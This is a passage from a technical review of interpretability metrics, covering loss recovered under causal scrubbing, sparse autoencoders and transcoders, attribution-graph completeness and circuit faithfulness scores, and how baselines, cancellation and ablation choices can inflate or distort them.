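which is less than half the 1.22 of the full hypothesis. On the loss-recovered scale, the constant guess would score (0.573 − 4.30) / (0.0003 − 4.30), or about 87%. A program that never looks at a parenthesis would therefore beat the team's most complete account of how the model works by 15 percentage points.

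This is possible because the zero point is so low. With shuffled labels, the model's output still matches the label 61% of the time, because most strings are unbalanced. A loss of 4.30 spread over the other 39% comes to about 11 per mistake, so the model typically gave the right answer a probability of less than 1 in 50,000. Cross-entropy loss is very high for confident mistakes, and all of the shuffled model's predictions are confident. A constant guess avoids these large losses because it is never confident.

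One of the authors later acknowledged that the write-up should have included this comparison, but argued that the 72% result was still meaningful. Scrubbing replaces activations with other real activations, so the scrubbed model remains as confident as the original and incurs a large loss whenever it is wrong. The author expected the scrubbed model to beat the constant guess after a simple adjustment to its confidence.

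The reported accuracy supports this. The scrubbed model is right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. If we kept the scrubbed model's answers but gave each a confidence of 82%, the loss would be −(0.82 ln 0.82 + 0.18 ln 0.18), or about 0.47, which is better than the 0.573 from always giving "unbalanced" a probability of 74%. So the scrubbed model retains information about whether the string is balanced. But this defense of the hypothesis relies on accuracy, and the percentage of loss recovered can't show that the information is there. Another reader replied that scores worse than a constant guess need extensive justification before anyone else should care about them.

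If we used the constant guess as the zero point instead, the four scores in the table would become roughly 48%, 8%, −19% and −113%. The order would stay the same, because changing the zero point only stretches the scale, but our impression of whether the explanation has passed would change. The loss of 0.53 for claims 1 and 2 sounds like success when reported as 88% recovered, but not when described as slightly better than guessing.

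### Induction heads and a different zero point

The other case study concerns induction heads in a two-layer language model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP layers. An induction head helps a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. For example, if a text mentions "Dursley", tokenized as "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Durs", the head attends to the token that followed the earlier "urs", which is "ley", and raises the logit for "ley".

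An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it can attend to, and copies a value from wherever they match. In the standard account, the query and the value come directly from the tokens at their own positions. The key comes from a first-layer head that copies the previous token, so the key at "ley" contains the information that "urs" came before it.

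Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90%, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries 51%. Together, they recovered only 35%. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes how the team used the scores to find what was missing:

| Change to the hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Include the average effect of all first-layer heads attending to the current or previous token | 62% |
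| Let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed when forming queries and keys | 91% |
| Replace that exemption with a claim that three of the heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

The team preferred a hypothesis that scored 86% to one that scored 91%, because it described more of the mechanism. The higher-scoring hypothesis left four heads unscrubbed, so anything those heads did counted in its favour. Refining the preferred hypothesis to account for punctuation and other tokens on which the previous-token head behaves unusually raised its score to 89%.

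These percentages aren't comparable with the ones for parentheses, because 0% here means the loss when the induction heads receive a different text from the rest of the model, rather than the loss with shuffled labels. That loss was 0.213 and the intact model's was 0.160, so the whole scale covers a difference of 0.053, which makes high percentages much harder to reach. Suppose shuffled labels would have given a loss of 5. The standard account, with a loss of about 0.194, would then have scored over 99%, but so would a hypothesis only slightly better than the claim that the induction heads do nothing useful. Researchers who report loss recovered therefore need to state what 0% means, including when they use the percentage to judge sparse autoencoders.

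### Errors that cancel

In both case studies, the true mechanism was unknown, so nobody could check whether a high score was deserved. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes tests on small artificial graphs whose mechanisms were known in advance. Causal scrubbing often did well. For a graph that adds four digits in a particular order, the researchers tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. The correct order had a scrubbed loss of zero, and the loss grew as the proposed order differed more from the correct one.

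Plainly false hypotheses can also pass causal scrubbing. In one example, the inputs are pairs of bits and the right answer is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The model instead always returns the first bit. The hypothesis is that it returns the second bit, so scrubbing can replace an input with any other that has the same second bit.

| Input | Right answer | Model's output | Model's error | Average error after scrubbing |
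|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing changes the expected error on every input, but the average stays at 0.5. The researchers count this as 100% of the loss recovered. The formula is undefined here, though, because shuffling the labels also produces an error of 0.5, which makes the denominator zero. The model does no better than chance, so there is no good performance to explain.

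Their other example avoids this problem. The model receives three digits followed by a final number that is either 1 or −1. It should return the sum of all four but always adds an extra 2, so its error is always 2. The hypothesis is that the model ignores the final number. Scrubbing therefore replaces this number at random:

- In half of the cases, the new number is the same as the old one, and the error is still 2.
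- In a quarter, −1 replaces 1. This lowers the output by 2, which happens to correct the model's mistake, so the error is 0.
- In the remaining quarter, 1 replaces −1. This raises the output by 2, and the error is 4.

The average error is still 2. Shuffled labels give an average error of 6, so the false hypothesis scores (2 − 6) / (2 − 6), or 100%. Squared errors would reveal only a small difference. The average squared error would rise from 4 to 6, compared with about 55.5 for shuffled labels, so the hypothesis would still recover about 96% of the loss.

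The researchers call this cancellation, and they expect it mainly when a model performs poorly. If a model makes no errors, scrubbing can't improve it on some inputs to offset the damage on others. Cancellation is therefore less of a concern for the parenthesis checker, which is nearly perfect on the strings in the study, than for language models, which can't predict most text with certainty.

Chan and colleagues had already described ways for errors to cancel inside the model. Suppose an induction head adds 10 to the logit of the right token, an inhibitory head subtracts 3, and some other component adds 3. The total is 10. A hypothesis that includes only the induction head also gives 10, so it seems to explain everything while missing two components. They think an exact match would be unlucky, but note that it could happen if a researcher kept adding helpful components to a hypothesis until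 it accounted for the whole score. Inhibitory heads do exist in real models, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

Splitting up noise has a similar effect. If a model's output contains a random error of size 2N, we can rewrite it as N + N without changing the model. If we then scrub the two halves independently, they partly cancel, and the variance of the error falls by half. This makes the scrubbed model look better than it should, which can hide that the explanation omits something useful elsewhere.

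Chan and colleagues' most extreme example is a guessing game. The model sees a number and is asked for the last bit of its hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model can't compute. Each round is easy or hard with equal probability. In an easy round, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong answer loses 1. In a hard round, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong answer loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0 in both. The best strategy for this model is to guess in easy rounds and say "I don't know" in hard ones, which earns 0.25 points per round on average.

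The false hypothesis is that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. Scrubbing therefore replaces a hard input whose answer is 1 with any input for which the hypothesis predicts an output of 1. Half of these are easy inputs on which the model guesses 1. The scrubbed model gives the right answer to a hard question half the time and says "I don't know" otherwise, which is worth 5 points per hard round. It loses a little on easy rounds, but the overall average rises from 0.25 to about 2.6. The extra correct answers come from the hypothesis, because the sampling procedure used the correct answer to choose the replacement. A score this far above the original would look suspicious, but a smaller gain of the same kind could offset the loss from a real omission in the hypothesis.

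### Same outputs, different algorithms

A hypothesis can also be right about everything a node outputs and wrong about how the node works. Two functions are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and intensionally equivalent if they also compute it in the same way. Quicksort and merge sort, two methods of sorting a list, are extensionally equivalent but take different steps.

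Causal scrubbing checks a node only up to extensional equivalence. If one node of the interpretation is "sort the list", a high score is compatible with any sorting method. *Practical Pitfalls* gives an example with two digits from 1 to 9, in which the graph computes a yes-or-no answer with one formula and the hypothesis uses another. The two formulas always agree on these digits, so the hypothesis has a scrubbed loss of zero. A reader pointed out that they agree only if both numbers have the same sign. Someone who took the hypothesis as a literal description of the graph would make wrong predictions when one number was positive and the other negative.

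Causal scrubbing can still sometimes tell two algorithms apart. Another reader noted that if the interpretation breaks quicksort down into several nodes and pairs them with parts of the model, a model that uses merge sort should fail the test. The ambiguity lies within each node, so smaller nodes leave less of it. The post's authors agreed, but were concerned that researchers easily forget how little a single node specifies when there is one obvious way to compute something.

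The same freedom causes difficulties on the model's side. Researchers can replace G with any graph that computes the same function, and they often need to. For instance, Chan and colleagues rewrote head 0.0's output as a predicted value plus an error so they could claim that only the predicted value matters. But the new graph doesn't have to resemble the network's own steps, so even a giant table of inputs and outputs would be allowed. Chan and colleagues call these rewrites one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach.

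### Proposed repairs and their costs

The simplest response to cancellation is to compare losses on each input and average the absolute differences. The gap is then 0.5 rather than 0 in the XOR example, and 1 rather than 0 in the example with the extra 2. *Practical Pitfalls* reports that Redwood Research's team said it had started to look at individual losses. Looking at individual losses makes it harder to compare many hypotheses quickly, which is what a single average is good for. It also wouldn't catch the inhibitory head, whose effect cancels within each input.

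Another option is to ignore the labels and compare the scrubbed model's outputs with the original model's. One reader suggested using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This would catch both of the artificial examples, because it detects disagreement that average loss can miss. Two models can have the same average loss and disagree about almost everything.

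Chan and colleagues decided against comparing outputs because an explanation would then have to account for noise. For example, it would have to reproduce the exact outputs of a network with random weights, even though that network does nothing interesting. In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls*, a defender of the original measure argued that if we want to know why a model does well on one dataset so that we can predict how it will do on another, we may not care about random interference that makes no difference on average.

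The reader who had suggested the divergence disagreed, arguing that a component with no net effect on the current data might be crucial, or harmful, on new data. On this view, if scrubbing the component changes the outputs at all, the hypothesis that it doesn't matter is false. This seems right when the aim is to describe the mechanism, especially when people will rely on the description for new kinds of input. The average loss is a reasonable choice if the question is only why the model scores as well as it does on a fixed dataset. The two measures test different claims, so anyone who reports a percentage should state which claim it concerns.

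Chan and colleagues propose adding an adversary. One party puts forward a hypothesis, and the adversary may add details to it, so that a swap is allowed only if both parties' hypotheses permit it. If the additions change the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important. In the example of the inhibitory head, the adversary would add that head to the hypothesis, and the predicted logit would fall from 10 to 7. In the example where splitting up head 2.1's input raised the score, the adversary would require all the terms to come from the same string, and the score would return to 77%.

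The adversary can also expose the false XOR hypothesis by adding the claim that the first bit matters whenever the second bit is 1. Scrubbing must then leave inputs 01 and 11 unchanged, with an error of 1 each, while 00 and 10 still have an average error of 0.5. The overall error rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

But restricting the swaps can't expose the false hypothesis about the model that adds 2. After any allowed swap, the error is 2 plus the new final number minus the old one, which is never negative. Causal scrubbing draws its replacements so that each number turns up as often as in the original data. The new and old numbers therefore have the same average, and the mean error is 2 whatever restrictions the adversary adds. Another reader suggested always using the single worst replacement that the hypothesis allows, and this does work here. If the new final number is always 1, the errors are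 2 and 4, the average is 3, and the score falls to 75%. *Practical Pitfalls* suggests that a worst-case measure may say less about how wrong a hypothesis is, because it depends on extreme cases.

The proposal also faces obstacles in principle. Chan and colleagues don't know what to do if the adversary wants a rewrite of the model that is incompatible with the original hypothesis, so that no combined graph exists. The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation whose ideas inspired much of the proposal, had worked on essentially the same problem without solving it. Chan and colleagues also expect the explanations that survive such a contest to be hard for people to understand. They doubt that any efficient procedure could reject every false explanation, because they suspect the task is NP-hard, meaning that no known method could solve it quickly in all cases.

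### The authors' later views

If causal scrubbing can pass false hypotheses, its low scores might be more trustworthy than its high ones. Shlegeris took roughly this position when he later reviewed the work and described it as a set of negative results about interpretability. He thought the scores were low because the explanations were poor.

The induction study gives him some support. Before publishing, the team described the experiment to some of the people behind the standard account and asked them to guess the score. They guessed close to 35%, so they apparently already knew that their account left a lot out. The score also rose as the team's later refinements added specific things that the heads respond to, such as the last three tokens.

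In a comment, another author expressed more doubt, admitting to not really knowing what the numbers mean. The first version of claim 3 about the parenthesis checker shows why that is a serious worry. Head 2.1 reports a string as unbalanced if it detects a problem at any position, and scrubbing draws the input at each position from a different string. Suppose each input has a 2% chance of carrying a stray signal that something is wrong. Over 40 positions, the chance of at least one stray signal is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. A description that is right 98% of the time at each position would then make the scrubbed model misclassify more than half of the longest balanced strings. In the real experiment, the loss on balanced strings was 3.61, which accounts for almost all of the damage. The low score correctly shows that the description is inexact, but it greatly exaggerates the error.

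In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls*, one of causal scrubbing's authors regretted having presented the method as a test of hypotheses. The author would rather have said that it derives a strong prediction from a hypothesis, which researchers can then compare with what the model does. A clear mismatch counts against the hypothesis, and the author had little sympathy for the complaint that the method sets too high a standard. But the author was unsure how much a middling score should count against a hypothesis, and nearly all the scores in the two case studies are middling.

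## Loss recovered when a sparse autoencoder replaces part of a model

Researchers judge sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's activations at one place from a few active features, by a different score that is also called loss recovered. This score is often close to 100%, whereas most causal scrubbing scores are middling. To compute it, researchers run the model up to that place, replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the later layers as usual, and measure how much the loss rises. They then compare this rise with the rise from deleting the activation.

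Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, give the formula as

loss recovered = (loss with reconstruction − loss with deletion) / (intact loss − loss with deletion)

where deletion means setting the activation to zero. The formula has the same form as the one for causal scrubbing, but 0% now means the loss after deletion, not the loss with shuffled labels.

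The two scores also test different things. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with ones from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, so a wrong claim about what a part represents can lower the score. An autoencoder's reconstruction approximates the activation on the same input, and its score doesn't depend on how people describe the features. Relabeling the feature for French text as "dogs" wouldn't change the score, which tests only whether the reconstruction keeps what later layers use to predict text.

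### How the baseline changes the score

Suppose a model's loss rises from 3.0 to 3.3 with the autoencoder's reconstruction. If zero ablation gives a loss of 11.0, the score is (3.3 − 11.0) / (3.0 − 11.0), or about 96%. If we use mean ablation as the baseline instead, and it gives a loss of 5.0, the score is (3.3 − 5.0) / (3.0 − 5.0), or 85%, even though the autoencoder raises the loss by 0.3 in both cases.

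Zero ablation is a very easy baseline to beat when the activation is the whole residual stream. Setting it to zero removes everything the earlier layers computed and gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training. A loss of 11.0 is slightly worse than the loss from guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens (ln 50,257, or about 10.8).

Almost any replacement scores well against this baseline. In the example, replacing the activation with its mean would score (5.0 − 11.0) / (3.0 − 11.0) = 75%, even though the mean is the same for every input and so carries no information about the text.

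Deleting the output of a single MLP layer usually raises the loss much less, because the residual stream still carries everything else to later layers. If this deletion raised the loss only to 3.6, a reconstruction with a loss of 3.3 would score 50%. Percentages for different parts of a model therefore aren't comparable.

### Restating the loss as training compute

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network. It recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but they warned that even a very poor explanation can score highly on this measure. They preferred to measure how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss as GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted. This was 10% of the compute used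 for GPT-4's pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

The two figures differ so much partly because loss falls slowly as compute increases. If loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, a rise from 3.0 to 3.3 corresponds to cutting compute to 1.1^−20, or about 15%, of the original. One could therefore describe the same autoencoder as recovering 96% or 85% of the loss, or as reducing the model to the level of one trained with about 15% of the compute.

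The compute figure has the advantage of not depending on an ablation, but calculating it requires the losses of comparable models trained with less compute, which outsiders often don't have. Like any average loss, it also does not show what the reconstruction lost.

Later evaluations have not adopted this measure as a standard. Karvonen and colleagues used the zero-ablation baseline again in 2025, and the more recent studies below report unexplained variance, agreement on the next token, or scores for graphs of features. None of them gives a compute figure to compare with GPT-4's 10%.

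### Transcoders and their error terms

An autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computes it. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few active features, so it can replace the layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

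*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model at once with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, but the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with over 80% confidence. Small errors can compound because an error in one layer changes the input to the next.

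To study a single prompt, the team therefore adds an error term at each layer, equal to the MLP's true output y minus the transcoder's output ŷ. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their original values. The corrected model matches the original exactly, but this is no evidence that the features are right, because ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y however bad the transcoder is. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds that the match holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it.

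The team draws the corrected model as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens. Its edges show how strongly each node directly affects another. Error nodes affect other nodes but have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show what causes the errors.

Researchers can't dismiss these errors as noise either. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "dark matter" for the part of the model's mechanisms that their transcoders miss, which appears in the attribution graph as error nodes. In one of their examples, a user disguises a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what led to the refusal.

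### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of an attribution graph depends on error nodes. To compute them, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives concise definitions:

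- Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens and not from errors. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
- Replacement is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens through features alone.

Suppose every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens and 20% from errors. Completeness is 0.80 whatever the shape of the graph. Replacement is 0.80² = 0.64 if every path from a token to the output has two steps, and 0.80⁴ ≈ 0.41 if every path has four.

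| Replacement for the MLP layers | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These scores come from Ameisen and colleagues' graphs of one prompt, made with 10-million-feature transcoders. Completeness is almost the same in both rows, so the gap in replacement may come mostly from the length of the paths rather than from how well the features explain each step. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Better reconstruction can also raise both scores. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, by letting a cross-layer transcoder use more of its active features on the layers that are hardest to reconstruct.

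Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may misdescribe the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known mechanism, in which a cross-layer transcoder can rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations and still match the outputs. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible case in a real model, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapses them into features in the first layer. If the model does strengthen the idea of Copenhagen step by step, the graph with the shorter paths is less faithful.

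The scores also miss some gaps in the explanation. They usually measure the full graph, but people read a pruned version. On one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and default pruning reduced it to 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70.

The completeness score doesn't count the fixed attention patterns as errors either, although the graph doesn't explain them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, and it would not have shown this even with a completeness score of 1.

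### A feature the model doesn't have

A transcoder can also reproduce a layer's outputs using features that play no part in the original computation. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example, presented as preliminary. The model returns the absolute value of each number in a list. It handles each number separately, using one neuron for positive values and another for negative ones.

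When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, it learned almost exactly these neurons as its features. He then made 5% of the training data a single repeated list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detects this list and writes out the answer. The model has no such feature and processes the list like any other. The sparsity penalty causes this difference because the model's own method needs three active features for this list and the memorised answer needs only one.

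The two methods respond differently to small changes. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the extra feature adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result in all three places. For 1, 1, 1 it correctly gives 1, 1, 1. For 0.9, 1, 1 it gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 if no other feature is active, whereas the model gives 0.9, 1, 1. Someone relying on the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the second output depends on the first input. Loss recovered could still be nearly perfect on data where the exact list is common and lists close to it are rare.

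Olah points out that a transcoder's computation can differ only so much from the model's, because the transcoder has to match the model's activations layer by layer. He also removed the extra feature by training the transcoder to match how the layer's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. But he doubts that researchers should aim for a perfect match in real models, where some of these responses may be side effects of storing many features in the same neurons.

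Researchers can test for such differences by making the same change in the original model and in its replacement. Ameisen and colleagues did this with the error terms included, so the two models agreed exactly before the change. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers. Transcoders with more features reconstructed activations better, but the largest were slightly worse at matching the original model's mechanism on this test.

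### Reconstruction and practical performance

An autoencoder that recovers more of the loss may still be unfaithful to the model's mechanism, and it may also be less useful than one that recovers less. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 sparse autoencoders of seven types and scored them on eight measures. One type, the Matryoshka autoencoder, learns general and specific features together. It recovered less of the loss than the leading types but did best on five of the eight measures at typical numbers of active features. They concluded that a good trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity is necessary but not sufficient for a useful autoencoder.

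Some of this evidence has since weakened. Chanin, who helped create the benchmark, audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and advised against using two of those five measures. At some settings, autoencoders scored lower on both measures the longer they trained.

But the Matryoshka type also did best on RAVEL, so the conclusion doesn't depend on these two alone. RAVEL tests whether researchers can change one fact in a model, such as the country Paris is in, without changing a related one, such as the language people speak there. Its overall score combines success at changing the fact and at leaving others alone. Chanin tested a version of this score and found it highly repeatable.

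Plain reconstruction error was the steadiest measure in Chanin's audit and the best at telling autoencoders apart. This may help explain why researchers keep optimising it, but a steady measure can still measure the wrong thing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, even though their feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values. Researchers have also trained autoencoders on networks with random weights as a check.

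### Raising the score without a better explanation

The simplest way to raise loss recovered is to let more features be active at once. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active features approaches the dimension of the activation, which is 768 for GPT-2 small. Adding more features to choose from can have a similar effect. An autoencoder with unlimited features could be extremely sparse and still reconstruct every activation perfectly by acting as a lookup table, with a separate feature for each possible activation and only one active at a time.

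Choosing an easy layer can also make a sparse autoencoder look better. Zhuo and colleagues allowed ten active features at every layer of Qwen3-8B. The autoencoders left 5–12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer.

The choice of test data can also inflate a score. Zhuo and colleagues excluded tokens with unusually large activations from both training and evaluation. Nearly all of these were the first token of a text. There can be good technical reasons for excluding them, but the resulting score doesn't cover them. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) write that most evaluations use only ordinary, unaltered text, although a paraphrase can change which features are active.

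A report should give the raw losses as well as the percentage recovered, so that a reviewer can recalculate the score against either baseline. This requires the loss of the intact model, the loss with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and the losses under zero and mean ablation. The report should also state which part of the model was replaced and at which layers, how many features the autoencoder has, how many are active per token, and what text it was tested on. If error terms were added back, the report must say so, because the output then matches the original model's however poor the reconstruction is. Scores for attribution graphs should be measured on the pruned graph that readers see.

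Even full loss figures for ordinary text may barely reflect a rare behaviour. Suppose the behaviour involves one token in a thousand, and the reconstruction raises the loss by 10 on those tokens and leaves it unchanged on the rest. The average loss rises by only 0.01, which lowers the score by about an eighth of a percentage point on the zero-ablation scale from the earlier example. Yet the reconstruction has lost almost everything the model needs for the behaviour. An explanation of that behaviour needs a separate loss figure for those tokens.

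## Circuit faithfulness scores and the analyst's choices

Averages can also hide rare failures when researchers run a circuit with everything else ablated. Three scores for comparing it with the full model are common:

- Normalised logit difference compares averages. Let m(C) be the circuit's average logit difference, m(M) the full model's, and m(∅) the average with every component ablated. The score is (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)), so 100% means that the circuit's average equals the model's. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also applies the formula after ablating the circuit itself, which should bring the score down to 0%.
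- KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares probability distributions. For each prompt it is Σ p ln(p/q), summed over tokens, where p is the model's probability for a token and q is the circuit's. Identical distributions give 0.
- Answer agreement is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model choose the same answer, whether or not it is right.

Wang and colleagues' 87% is a simpler version of the first score, without m(∅).

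Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong name on each of four prompts and gets the last one wrong. With everything ablated, the logit difference is 0.

| | Logit differences | Normalised logit difference | Average KL divergence | Answer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 3, 3, 3, −1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Circuit A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 150% | 0.41 | 75% |
| Circuit B | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, −1 | 81% | 0.005 | 100% |

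Circuit A has a much higher logit-difference score than Circuit B because it leaves out whatever causes the model's mistake, but Circuit B describes the model better.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* found the same pattern in real circuits for IOI. The researchers tested Wang and colleagues' 26 heads and circuits from three automatic search methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time if this hardly changes the output, Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep, and EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients. These are the results under mean ablation:

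| Circuit | Normalised logit difference | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 117% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 149% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The Edge Pruning circuit has the highest logit-difference score but reproduces the fewest of the model's errors. An overall agreement rate would obscure this, because the model made only 884 errors on 100,000 prompts. The 26-head circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts. All three search methods looked for circuits with a low KL divergence from the model, so targeting the model's outputs rather than the right answers did not ensure that the circuits reproduced its errors.

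Many of the model's errors that the 26-head circuit fails to reproduce depend on heads it omits. The researchers searched for heads to add at particular token positions and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts. With 63 additions, it reproduced 75% of the model's errors instead of 14%, while agreement on the other prompts fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Some of the added heads carry information about the object that changes hands, such as a bone, and this alters what the S-inhibition heads do. The object plays no part in the three-step algorithm for IOI, but when the researchers replaced the information about it with information from the same sentence about a snack, the circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

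Scores can exceed 100% because ablation sometimes removes pathways that work against the right answer, as *Circuit Condensation* (2026) notes. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 348% for a circuit that handles one kind of ambiguous sentence.

### High performance and closeness to the model

Whether a faithfulness score of 150% is good depends on what the researcher wants to know. In *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that some researchers use faithfulness to find the parts of a model that help it do a task, while others use it to find every part that affects performance, including those that make it worse.

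The benchmark has a separate score for each purpose. Both apply to a search method rather than to one circuit. The method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If f(k) is the normalised logit difference of the circuit with a share k of the connections, then

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards high performance. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is best at 0. A method whose circuits score 150% at almost every size has a CPR of about 1.5 and a CMD of about 0.5. If they score 100% instead, the CPR falls to 1 and the CMD improves to 0. The first method wins on CPR and the second on CMD.

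CMD is still an imperfect measure of closeness because f is an average over prompts, so errors can cancel, as in causal scrubbing. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tested circuits on several of the benchmark's tasks. On a set of hard science questions, a circuit with 1% of the connections in Google's Gemma-2 model preserved 80% of the model's right answers but only 54% of its wrong ones.

Both integrals also give most of their weight to large circuits, since half the range lies between 50% and 100% of the connections. Random circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small have a CMD of 0.75, the same value they would have if f stayed at 0 until the circuit contained half the connections and then rose linearly to 1. Circuits with up to 1% of the connections, about 325 in GPT-2 small, are the ones a person could hope to study by hand, but they make up only 1% of the range.

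### Small changes to the ablation

A circuit's score also depends on details of the ablation that can look unimportant. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to replace a component's output everywhere or only along certain connections
- what to replace it with
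- at which token positions
- whether to damage a normal run or repair an altered one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They reviewed seven earlier studies and found seven different combinations.

Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole heads with means, at specific token positions, and got a faithfulness score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced signals only along the connections outside the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%, even though this method matches the original hypothesis most closely. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every token position than at specific ones. Using more prompts to compute the means raised the score.

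The faithfulness score also depends on whether the analyst averages across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent on single prompts, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero.

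Some of these differences arise because the methods test different things. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name comes next, but zero ablation removes it, so only a circuit tested under zero ablation has to include the components that compute it. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. They recommend testing claims about connections by ablating connections, and claims about token positions by ablating at those positions, but otherwise see no clearly correct method.

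### Misranked circuits

Unstable scores could still be useful if they always ranked the better circuit higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* on pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither had an advantage from including more of the model.

For each circuit they computed two numbers. F is the average KL divergence from the model on 100 prompts, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Q is the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the model's, measured under resampling ablation. Call the circuit with the higher Q the better one, B, and the other the worse one, W. The pair is misranked if

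Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

so that anyone choosing by F would pick the worse circuit. One task, Greater-Than, has a different Q. The model completes a phrase such as "from 1741 to 17", and Q is the share of answers later than 41.

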